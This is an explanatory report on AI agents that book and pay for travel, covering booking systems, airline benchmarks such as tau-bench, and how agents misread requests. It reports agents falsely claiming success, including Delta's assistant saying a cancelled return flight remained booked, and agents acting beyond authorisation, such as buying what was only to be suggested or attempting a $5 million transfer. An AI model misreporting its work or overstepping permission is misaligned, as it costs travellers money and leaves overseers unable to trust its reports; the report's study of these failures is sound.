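# AI agents that book travel and make payments: oversight, authorisation and error recovery

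## What happens when an AI agent books and pays for a trip?

An AI agent is a system that acts on a user's behalf instead of only giving advice. In travel, an agent can search for flights and hotels, reserve them, pay for them, and change or cancel the bookings. Agents generally run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce language by training on vast amounts of text and can also turn an ordinary sentence into a command for other software. Meta released an agent of this kind, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI released Dots on 29 September. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Instinct and SpaceXAI were also offering personal agents by November.

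An agent's mistakes are harder to undo than a chatbot's because the agent spends money. *AI Concierge Services*, an August 2026 blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, opens with a traveller who asks for an oceanfront hotel in Naples. The agent books a nonrefundable one in Naples, Florida, but the traveller's flight is to Rome.

The running example is an invented trip, adapted from that case. A traveller in Chicago wants flights to Naples, Italy, and a refundable hotel there for 12 to 16 May, for at most $1,800 in total. The best match is a round-trip flight at $1,050 and a hotel at $640. Together they cost $1,690, which is $110 under the limit.

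### From request to ticket

The agent first has to turn the traveller's sentence into the fields that a booking system accepts: a departure city, a destination airport (NAP is the code for Naples, Italy), dates, the number of passengers, a price ceiling and a filter for refundable rates. This is the language model's main task, and the agent provider, the company that offers the agent to the user, is responsible for making sure it is done well. The traveller asked for a refundable hotel but didn't say whether the flight should be refundable, so the agent has to ask or guess.

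To search for a trip, the agent queries the supplier (the airline, hotel or other business that provides the travel service) or an intermediary such as an online travel agency, which sells flights and rooms from many suppliers. Whoever runs the database being searched is responsible for its contents. The agent needs live results because a language model relying on its training can produce a plausible flight, with a number and a departure time, that no airline operates.

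The price in a search result can change before the agent buys. An airline sells seats in the same cabin at several prices, with a limited number at each, and other customers are buying those seats while the agent compares options. Some search sites also show slightly old prices because that is quicker than asking the airline every time. The agent should therefore check the price with the seller just before it buys, and even that new quote usually expires. If the fare for the Naples trip rises from $1,050 to $1,170 between search and purchase, the total becomes $1,810, which is over budget.

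The same check should also return the conditions. An airline attaches rules to each fare that cover refunds, change fees, the payment deadline and sometimes the required length of the trip, so two passengers in the same row can hold tickets with different rules. Hotels attach conditions to each room rate, and often sell the same room at a lower nonrefundable price and at a higher price with free cancellation up to a deadline. Because refunds depend on the rate booked, the $640 option is a match only if the agent picks the refundable rate and makes any cancellation before the deadline. The seller is responsible for stating the conditions correctly, and the agent provider is responsible for passing them on to the traveller.

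When the agent makes a reservation, the supplier's computer creates a record with a name, dates and a reference code. The supplier's database is the system of record, which means it determines what the traveller has booked. Payment companies keep their own systems of record for charges. At this stage, an airline reservation holds seats, often only for a limited time, but it is not a ticket.

The merchant of record, the company that charges the user's card, then requests payment. It may be the airline or hotel itself or the intermediary that made the sale. The request travels over a card network to the issuer, the bank or other company that gave the user the card, and the issuer approves or declines it. The Chicago traveller may well end up with two merchants of record, one for the flight and one for the hotel, even if booking both in one chat felt like a single purchase. The hotel may also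 charge nothing until arrival, in which case $640 of the budget is committed but doesn't yet show on any statement. If the traveller later disputes a charge, the issuer and the card network can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback.

After payment, the airline or an agency acting for it issues the ticket. If this step fails, the traveller can have a reference code and even a pending charge on the card, but no valid ticket. It is therefore too early for an agent to report success when it has only seen the code.

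The supplier handles changes and cancellations under the terms of the booking and any applicable law. If an intermediary made the sale, the traveller often has to go through it to request them. The agent provider can pass on the request, but it cannot change an airline's ticket itself.

The traveller sees a single chat window, but a booking can involve more parties than those listed above. Morgan Lewis points out that one company may develop the agent and another operate it, while several booking platforms supply the inventory and another firm processes the payment.

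### What the model does and what the booking system does

In many designs, the language model interprets the request and picks from a fixed set of commands, such as "price this flight" or "cancel this ticket", and a conventional booking program, not the model, carries out the command. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) describes this design in the airline Delta's assistant, where the model reads the customer's message and calls tools that connect to Delta's reservation and ticketing systems.

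An advantage of this division is that the booking program can reject a return date before the departure date, or a total above $1,800, every time and without having to interpret language. In a more cautious version, the model only fills in the ordinary booking form, and the traveller presses the purchase button.

A model can issue a valid command that is still the wrong one. If it chooses Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy, a booking program will still reserve the room, because the city and its hotels are real. The model can also be wrong about what happened, because it can write "your hotel is booked" when the booking database contains no such reservation. In August 2026, Delta's assistant described a passenger's return flight as still booked when the airline's refund record listed it as cancelled. The safe practice is for the agent to look up the booking after each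 action and report what it finds.

### Bookings that depend on one another

A round trip can be a single ticket with two coupons, one for each flight. According to View from the Wing, removing the outbound flight and keeping the return may mean exchanging or reissuing the ticket at that day's price for the new itinerary, and a one-way fare is sometimes higher than the original round-trip fare. The Chicago traveller's instruction to "cancel the flight out but keep the flight home" could therefore require a new purchase, even though a traveller would expect to be able to drop one flight.

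The flight and the hotel depend on each other in a different way. They are separate contracts, and unless they were sold as a package, neither seller has any reason to care about the other. If the airline cancels the flight, the hotel still expects a guest on 12 May. If the hotel rate jumps from $640 to $800 after the agent buys the flight, the traveller has a $1,050 ticket and only $750 left for the room. A person booking by hand runs the same risk but tends to notice halfway through that something has gone wrong, whereas an agent may have to be built to detect this.

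### Three ways to connect an agent to a booking

Muse books travel by using websites directly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated cloud computer with its own browser, from which the agent acts across a person's apps. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that it can navigate websites and fill out forms. In principle, it can therefore book with any airline or hotel that sells online and doesn't block it. However, it has to interpret pages designed for people, where the cancellation terms may be behind a link in small type.

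An agent like this needs the user's logins and a way to pay. Meta (2026) keeps credentials in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, and a separate program called the Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Stripe, a payments company, supplies its digital wallet, Link. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the method that a US user has saved in the wallet. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Either way, Muse asks the user to approve the total in the chat before the purchase. The total alone would not show whether the $640 room is refundable, so the value of this approval depends heavily on what other details appear with it.

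Payment may also differ between shops. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026) reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three checkout paths.

An approved interface is a channel that a supplier or booking platform has opened to outside software, which the agent uses instead of the web page. The agent sends a structured request, and the seller's system returns labelled fields (price, currency, cancellation deadline), which leave much less room for misreading. Southwest has built a plugin that lets people book its flights with ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. But the seller has to choose to offer such an interface, and United, as the headline indicates, is restricting agents instead.

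Delta Concierge is a supplier's own assistant, built into the airline's app. Delta announced it in January 2025, and at first it mostly answered questions about flights and benefits, tracked bags and located travel credits. In 2026 it gained the ability to take actions for customers. MyJoyOnline's *Travel with confidence*, a repost of Delta's advice to summer travellers, describes a beta version that can cancel a flight and offer alternatives when weather or operations disrupt one. In June, Delta's marketing chief said it reached 5% of app users, according to View from the Wing. CAPA's *Delta Air Lines expands Delta Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* reports that by August the airline had extended it to every member of its SkyMiles loyalty programme.

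In this arrangement the agent provider and the supplier are the same company, so Delta can hardly blame an outside developer's agent for misreading its website. But Delta runs the assistant for its own business, so there is no reason to expect it to look for a cheaper seat with a competitor. The powers Delta describes also concern existing trips, so the Chicago traveller would have to find and buy the flight another way.

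### How much people use them

Muse has attracted a very large audience in a short time. The most detailed figures come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, via TechCrunch and UA.News' *Meta’s Muse reached 10.2 million downloads in the US in 40 days*. Muse had 10.2 million US downloads in its first 40 days and first reached 2.5 million daily users on 16 October. Thirty per cent of US users were still opening the app a week after installing it. Some of this growth came from advertising, as Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October. Meta launched the agent in the United Kingdom in November. According to Cyprus Mail, it can make online purchases there but cannot at first access bank statements.

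People who download Muse don't necessarily book with it, and they also use it for email and errands that involve no purchase. Companies that receive orders from agents count them, and their numbers are tiny. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports figures that Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, gave analysts on 4 November. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries in all, or fewer than two in a million. Uber can count only the orders it recognises as an agent's, and an agent using a browser with the customer's own login may look much like the customer. But even if Uber missed 99 out of every 100 agent orders, the share would still be below 0.02%.

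Ordering a car is weak evidence about planning a holiday, because it takes a median of 50 seconds by hand and an agent can save little time. But travel companies also report few bookings through agents. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number that come through agents "very non-material", Osmonbekov writes. At Booking Holdings, traffic from language models accounts for less than 1% of room nights, according to PYMNTS, and that figure probably includes people who followed a chatbot's link and then booked for themselves. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, called the volumes "still quite modest" in a Bloomberg interview that Shaikh quotes in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. Airbnb and Delta have their own assistants to promote and may want to play down outside agents, but it is unlikely that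 all three companies are wrong about the order of magnitude.

People's reluctance to let an agent make the purchase is one likely reason. In March 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 5,700 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and India for Expedia Group. It found that 53% were comfortable letting AI suggest travel options, but only 8% were comfortable booking through an AI platform, and 66% would not trust an AI assistant to buy or book anything for them. Expedia sells travel and would lose business to agents, so its report's framing, that travellers prefer "trusted brands", deserves some suspicion. The interviews also took place six months before Muse existed. Even so, the general finding that people are reluctant to book through AI fits the order counts.

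The same survey found that 8% of US and UK travellers currently rely on AI chatbots and agents when planning a trip, which is easy to confuse with the 8% figure for booking. Amatriain repeats the planning figure in *The AI Trust Gap*, Expedia's own commentary, without limiting it to those two countries. Interest in using AI for planning is much higher. PYMNTS cites research by its own polling arm in which 70% of consumers were interested in using agentic AI to plan travel.

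## How often do agents complete a booking correctly?

The top AI models complete about 80% of tasks on the best-known test of airline bookings. The test uses a made-up airline, though, and there seems to be no comparable figure for agents such as Muse that buy real tickets with their users' money. How well the 80% applies to the Chicago traveller depends on what the test counts as a success.

### A made-up airline

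Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench (tau-bench) in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 tasks for an agent to carry out at an airline with 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities.

In every task, a language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions, and the agent handles customer support for an airline. The agent gets a written policy on matters such as baggage, changes and cancellations, and 13 tools, six of which change the airline's database. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead.

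When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent gets no credit unless the two match exactly and it has told the customer any facts the task requires. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a results page from a company that routes requests to many AI models, describes an agent that correctly downgraded five business-class reservations but scored zero because it told the customer the saving was $14,965 instead of $23,553.

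Checking the system of record makes sense because an agent can't pass by just claiming to have booked a flight. But the agent in this test works for the airline and is given the rules and tools. An agent like Muse has to find the same rules on websites, which makes that part of its job harder.

### From 35% to 80%

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks in Sierra's own runs. Much of the difficulty came from the airline's rules. In a separate comparison, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o without those rules, and its score dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%. They also reviewed by hand 36 of its failures on the benchmark's online-shop tasks. In 55% of these, the agent had entered a wrong detail or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in 19% it finished only part of what the customer wanted.

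A year later, researchers at Princeton ran the same 50 airline tasks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of them, and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort passed 30%.

Errors in the test caused some of the failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the records of 13 models' runs and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of them, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent could fail by following the rules. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors.

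Removing the faulty tasks raises the top score from 58.8% to 83.1%. The first figure is from Princeton's results page for the full set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and the second is from *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which has only the 26 tasks without known faults. Each model tried every task five times, so the 83.1% is 108 of 130 attempts. The runs are part of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 models, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

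The latest scores come from OpenRouter's own runs on τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%, ahead of Qwen3.5 at 79.5%. The top 25 entries span 3.5 points, and a model's score typically varies by one to four points between runs, so the order at the top means little. So many models score just under 80% that some of the remaining failures may well come from the test. OpenRouter notes that its simulated customer, itself a language model, sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished. Princeton's 83.1% comes from a different set of tasks, so the gap between it and GPT-5.1's 80.0% isn't evidence that one model is better.

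Agents that talk on the phone do much worse than agents that use text. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in 2026, corrects many of the airline tasks and adds calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents passed 26–38% of the customer-service tasks under these conditions. Text agents passed about 85% if they reasoned before answering and about 54% if they didn't. The main problem for voice agents was identifying the caller, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or an email address can't open the right account.

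### Passing by doing nothing

In many airline tasks, the correct response is to refuse the request. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 τ² airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused every request would pass a refusal task as well as one that had read the policy.

An agent's overall score can overstate how often it completes purchases correctly. On a set of 50 tasks, a model could score 80% by passing all 24 refusal tasks but only 16 of the 26 tasks that require a change, which is 62%. The true figure for the leading models is probably higher, since agents also fail some refusal tasks by cancelling things they shouldn't.

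The score also doesn't measure how the agent reached the result. An agent that spent $1,690 on the right trip to Naples without asking would get full marks. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an agent can make a change without the customer's confirmation and still pass. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but gives that judgement zero weight.

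### Getting it right every time

A single average also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where someone can test ten versions and keep one that works. A traveller can't simply discard the wrong tickets, so pass^k is the better measure for bookings.

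To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose an agent books a flight correctly in 6 of 8 attempts. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 15 contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 54%. At least one attempt succeeds in 27 of the pairs, so pass@2 is 96%.

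Even an agent that gets most bookings right will often make a mistake somewhere in a long series of them. If each booking independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of ten correct bookings in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one booking. If the Naples trip takes thirty steps, from typing in the airport code to checking the hotel's cancellation deadline, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99^30, or about 74%.

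Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only rough guides. A wrong airport code at the second step makes the booking wrong even if the agent does every later step well. But an agent that rereads the itinerary before paying can catch the mistake and correct it.

Errors also cluster by type of request. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the online-shop tasks in τ-bench. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all eight attempts at a task about 2% of the time. The measured rate, called pass^8, was close to 25%, because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

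Two agents that both average 80% can therefore be very different to use. An agent that always succeeds on four of five equally common kinds of trip and always fails on the fifth has a pass^10 of 80%, and its user can learn which trips to book by hand. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every trip has a pass^10 of about 11%, and its user can't predict which bookings will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues measured where real models fall between these extremes. A task scores 1 for consistency if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two. On the 26 clean airline tasks, the most consistent model averaged 0.77, and five of the 13 models on Princeton's results page averaged below 0.5. In an example from OpenRouter, GPT-4o mini cancelled a reservation against policy in one run of a task and refused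 to cancel it in another.

When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased the requests without changing their meaning, one model lost 26% of its accuracy, although most lost less than half of that. They also used a language model to check the records of each run for broken rules. The three most reliable models broke a rule in only 1–3% of airline tasks, but across all models the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

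### Planning a trip and buying it

Many travel benchmarks test only the itinerary, not the booking. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, a plan passes only if it meets all 13 requirements, eight based on common sense and five on the traveller's request. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that on its hardest queries a basic agent passed 2.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the paper's own system, which divides the work among several agents. A plan for several days has many more parts that must fit together than a round trip with one hotel, so these low scores don't mean that agents fail at 60% or more of bookings.

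Newer planning tests model users more realistically. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses real travellers' queries, including some that have no solution. *Trip+* (2026) tests whether an agent can meet a new requirement without dropping the old ones. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) finds that even strong models struggle to do this while keeping to limits that apply to the whole trip.

A planning benchmark counts the Chicago traveller's task as complete once the agent finds the $1,050 flight and the $640 hotel. If the agent then reserved the nonrefundable version of the room, the benchmark would not detect the mistake. To measure purchases, researchers have to let the agent make or change bookings. *T1-Bench* (2026) does this with simulated customers who book, change and cancel services. *WebPageBench* (2026) tests agents on imitation hotel and rail sites and uses each site's log to check whether they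 succeeded.

*ClawBench* (2026) comes closer to real shopping, with 153 everyday tasks, many of them orders or reservations, on 144 live websites. The agent faces real login pages, forms and bot defences. However, the evaluation stops at the final submission, so it can't show whether the seller would have accepted the order or issued a ticket.

Live websites are also hard to test agents on because they change. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier check in which 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. It also cites a comparison in which an AI judge agreed with people on how agents had performed only 68% of the time.

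### Live prices, real money and undecided travellers

The simulated airline leaves out much of what makes a real booking difficult. Its database changes only when the agent changes it, so the Naples fare could never rise from $1,050 to $1,170 between the search and the purchase. No bank can decline the card, and no hotel can demand payment for a room booked by mistake. The agent also starts with working tools, whereas Kirgis and colleagues note that pop-ups and puzzles meant to block bots regularly hold up agents on the open web.

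Simulated customers are also unusually clear about what they want. Yao and colleagues kept rewriting each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. The Chicago traveller, by contrast, didn't say whether the flight should be refundable, and might decide halfway through to leave on 13 May instead. An agent can misread a real request in many ways that a carefully worded task rules out.

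The seller's website may also be at fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes pages that an agent can reach and read but that lack the information it needs to decide. If a hotel doesn't publish its cancellation deadline, even a perfect agent can't confirm that the $640 rate fits the request.

In November 2026 a journalist at the travel magazine Afar tested three tools on live fares, asking for a nonstop flight to Cancún from any airport in the Washington, D.C., area, with fixed dates and rules about bags. Google's Gemini agent clicked through dozens of Google Flights screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 JetBlue flight. It then filled in the passenger details and stopped to ask before buying. Google's AI Mode, a conversational search tool that doesn't make the purchase, found a $629 fare in less than ten seconds and gave a booking link. Meta's Muse found the same $629 fare in three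 minutes and offered to book it.

The slowest tool also found the most expensive flight, but this was one journalist's test of one route, and the results might differ on another day. The fares may also not be for equivalent flights. Muse described one option as saving money with a tight layover, so that option wasn't nonstop, and Afar doesn't make clear whether it was the $629 fare. The article doesn't report that any of the three tools completed a ticket purchase, so it compares how well they search and fill in forms, not how often they would buy the right flight.

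## How do agents misread what a traveller wants?

Simulated customers in tests like τ-bench work from complete instructions, but real people leave things out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with full instructions in front of them conveyed everything to a chatbot only 34% of the time. It also cites a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times as likely as language models to ask a follow-up question.

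An agent has to fill gaps in a traveller's request, and it can go wrong in four ways. It can pick the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, drop one of the traveller's conditions, buy something the traveller only wanted it to suggest, or understand the request but carry out a different operation. The distinction matters because a safeguard against one of these errors often doesn't prevent the others.

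### The wrong Naples

Suppose the agent buys the Chicago traveller's flight to Naples, Italy, and then types "Naples" into a hotel site that lists the city in Florida first. It books a refundable room there for $640 on the right dates. The booking meets every condition the traveller stated, but the hotel is in the wrong country.

Vague wording may be more dangerous than a missing detail, because the agent has less reason to notice a problem. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete versions of office, coding and software-tool tasks by removing one or two details from each. Leading models could do the original tasks at least in part. In a side experiment with one model, they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. The model often made a confident wrong assumption when the wording was vague, whereas a deleted detail could prompt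 it to ask.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the software-tool tasks when details were removed, and 78% when it could also question a simulated user. It had solved all the original versions in at least one of three attempts. Models differed greatly in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of runs on the software-tool tasks and 81% on the coding tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% and 0%. Not asking was sometimes reasonable, since agents could work out the missing detail in 20 of the 100 software-tool versions and 35 of the 100 coding versions.

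In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. A model passed a pair only if it did the sound task and held back on the flawed one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. The models averaged 51% when the flaw was a missing detail and 39% when it was an ambiguous action.

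One result seems to contradict this, but it comes from runs in which nobody answered the agents' questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, each in a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. Agents succeeded in 25% of runs when the goal was vague and only 12.5% when it was missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that the order would have reversed if every question had received a full answer, with success rates of 31.6% for vague goals and 36.6% for missing ones. Agents presumably ask more often when they can see that something is missing.

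A place name like "Naples" can seem complete even though it could mean the city in Italy or the one in Florida. The agent should match every place name to one specific place, with a country and an airport code or street address, and show the traveller that version instead of repeating the original word.

### The refund condition that disappears

Park Jung-in (2026), a South Korean law professor, describes a hypothetical case in a November column for the news agency Newspim. A customer tells an agent to book only a fully refundable room, for at most ₩300,000. The agent pays ₩250,000 for a nonrefundable room, which meets the budget but not the refund condition. The Chicago traveller would have the same problem if the agent booked the nonrefundable version of the $640 room.

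The agent keeps the budget but loses the refund condition because a price is easier to check. It is one number that appears in every search result, and a program can easily compare it with a limit, while refund terms are often a paragraph of text with a deadline and exceptions. Nonrefundable rooms also tend to be cheaper, so an agent that has lost the refund condition and is still trying to save money will tend to pick one.

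Long tasks make such losses more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that stop applying an earlier condition, such as "new only", partway through a task. The condition drops out of the text the model is actively using, or later subgoals displace it. Booking a trip that involves a flight search, a hotel search and two checkouts is long enough for this to happen.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that over long conversations, models increasingly broke prohibitions but kept doing what they were required to do. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four models with detailed data. One of the lasting requirements was to begin messages with a status label, so the study shows that an agent can look obedient, with every message in the right format, after it has stopped following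 other rules. Labelling messages is very different from checking a hotel's refund terms, so the study doesn't show that "refundable only" is safer wording than "nothing nonrefundable".

Besides forgetting, an agent can see a problem and carry on anyway. Some of the flaws that Liu and colleagues planted came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools. An agent may therefore book a hotel room even when the page shows "nonrefundable" in large type.

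A safer design keeps the traveller's conditions in a list outside the conversation and has ordinary software compare that list with the seller's offer before payment. Park argues that the agent should show the full price and refund terms and stop if they conflict with a condition the customer has marked as essential. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes a related software layer for safety rules, which stores earlier constraints and shows the model the relevant ones again when it resumes a task. Both approaches depend on the agent having recorded the condition correctly.

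### A recommendation that becomes a purchase

Morgan Lewis's list of possible errors includes booking a hotel that the agent was only meant to recommend. An agent can easily make this mistake because people use the same words to ask for a suggestion and to ask for a booking. "Find me a refundable hotel in Naples for under $700" could mean either. If the agent books a $640 room that the traveller wanted to compare with two others, it has bought without permission, even if the city, dates, price and refund terms are all right.

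Huang and colleagues' work is most relevant here because the constraints in their tests are mainly rules about what the agent may do or access and when it needs approval. Agents kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, 46.6% when the rules were ambiguous and 4.7% when the rules were absent. The last figure is low partly because the scoring penalised agents for breaking rules that nobody had told them about, so the result for ambiguous rules is the fairer measure.

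Agents finished about as many tasks without the rules (77.5%) as with complete instructions (77.0%). An agent that doesn't know the goal tends to get stuck, but one that doesn't know the limits of its permission can still produce what looks like finished work. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Even with full answers to all those questions, the estimated success rate on tasks with unclear rules rose by only about three percentage points.

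Liu and colleagues found little sign that agents are more careful when an action has consequences. Agents correctly held back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changing something and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests whether agents seek approval, ask for missing details and recognise impossible requests. The best system completed 48.6% of the 516 tasks.

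Agents can make fewer of these errors by interpreting requests better, but they can't tell whether "find me a hotel" means search or book if the traveller hadn't considered the difference. Requiring the traveller's authorisation before the agent can pay is more reliable.

### The Delta passenger's flight home

On 3 August 2026 Colleen McCarthy, a Delta customer, posted that Delta Concierge, the assistant in the airline's app, had cancelled both flights of a round trip between New York and Los Angeles that she had booked with miles. By her account, she wanted to cancel only the flight out. The agent seems to have interpreted her request correctly and then done something else.

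View from the Wing, a travel blog, quotes the assistant's reply to McCarthy, which confirmed that it had cancelled her outbound flight and said "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked". But the refund confirmation she posted lists both flights. Delta had returned all 32,400 miles and the full $11.20 in taxes, and the refund number was given as "null". McCarthy wrote that customer service told her it couldn't help, and that a one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much. That would be a little under 64,800 miles if she was comparing it with the whole round trip.

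The refund confirmation is the strongest evidence because it is Delta's own record of the transaction. She is the only source for what customer service told her. The article doesn't quote her original request, so she may have phrased it less clearly than she remembered. An unclear request could explain the wrong cancellation, but not why the assistant then described the flight home as still booked. The article includes no response from Delta.

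The blog View from the Wing infers that Concierge may have sent Delta's systems a request to cancel the entire ticket, or that those systems may have treated a narrower request that way. The assistant may then have described what McCarthy wanted without checking what had happened. This explanation fits the evidence and the way airlines sell round trips, since dropping one flight can mean reissuing the ticket at a new price. But without Delta's logs, it is impossible to tell whether the language model chose the wrong command or the booking system mishandled the right one.

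Either way, the false statement was only one of two faults. An accurate message would have told McCarthy at once that she had no flight home, but the seat would still have been gone. The assistant could have prevented the loss only by finding out what keeping the return flight would cost and getting her agreement before it refunded anything, as View from the Wing also recommends. The higher price may have been correct under Delta's rules, in which case the sensible choice might have been to keep the original ticket.

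Agents in tests also act in the wrong order. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The remedy is for the booking system to return the full effect of a change, including which flights it removes and what it costs, before the agent commits to it.

Airline staff make similar mistakes. View from the Wing mentions a Virgin Atlantic employee who, a month earlier, had cancelled a reader's confirmed business-class award ticket without permission. One passenger's experience with Concierge doesn't show that it is worse than a call centre, or how often it fails. But a software fault could affect many passengers in the same way, and in June Delta was planning to extend Concierge to all its app users in July.

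### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

McCarthy had no obvious reason to doubt a message from the airline's own app. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how often agents report success when they have failed, using 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench by eight model families. In one example, an airline agent tells the customer it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database contains no refund.

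Of the 1,797 runs in the airline part of the test, 393 failed. In 45% of the failures the agent claimed success, in 38% it admitted that it couldn't do the task or handed the customer over, and the rest were unclear. Across all three parts of the test, the rate of false claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons before answering. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often explained why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

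An agent's claim of success is still some evidence that it succeeded. The agents succeeded in 78% of the airline runs. If they also claimed success in every one of those runs, a customer who heard such a claim could be about 89% confident that it was true, compared with 78% without the claim. Roughly one claim in nine would still be false, which is too many for a traveller to rely on the claim alone.

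The 45% may overstate how often agents invent a result. Advani labelled the failed runs by searching for certain phrases in the agent's last message, so an agent that changed the wrong reservation and accurately reported the change could count as a false success. Some of the failures may also be debatable. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists 17 gaps in benchmark rules, including one that leaves it unclear whether a customer who isn't allowed to change a flight may cancel it and book again. In one such task, GPT-5 treated this as allowed in one attempt and as forbidden in another.

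Asking a second model to read the conversation doesn't help much in detecting false claims of success. Advani measured how often five models found a conversation with a false claim more suspicious than one with a true claim. The best model did so 64% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The models tended to trust confident language, which false claims contain. They dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. A simple program based on word patterns reached about 83%, but when it flagged a tenth of all conversations for a person to review, half of the flags were false alarms.

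False reports can also spread to places where a traveller might look for confirmation, such as a calendar. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight booking but didn't check the resulting page, though it had been told to. It declared the booking complete and added both flights to a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed".

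### Looking up the booking

The software can instead look up the booking in the supplier's database, the system of record. After each action, it retrieves the reservation by its reference code, including the status, names, dates, city, price and conditions. It compares these details with what the agent was trying to do, then uses them to write the message to the traveller, rather than relying on the model's account of events. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' progress reports in general are useful for diagnosing problems, but unsafe as the only authority when the software running the task can check the facts directly.

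Some evidence suggests that independent checks reduce false claims of success. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the simulated customer can check whether a fix has worked, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline part. Advani does not treat this as proof, because the two parts differ in other ways and the telecom figure rests on about 15 cases.

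For the Delta passenger, a lookup would have returned no active flight home, so the assistant could not have described one as booked. The same check catches a hotel reservation that was never made. It can also catch the nonrefundable room if "refundable" is still on the list of conditions, but after payment that is usually too late. The software should therefore also compare the offer with that list before it pays. A lookup won't help when the traveller only wanted the agent to suggest a room, because the record will show a valid booking.

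Checking a booking against the agent's command will not catch a misread destination. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel in Naples, Italy, and the agent asks for a room in Naples, Florida. The hotel's record will match the command in every field, because the agent made the mistake before it sent the command.

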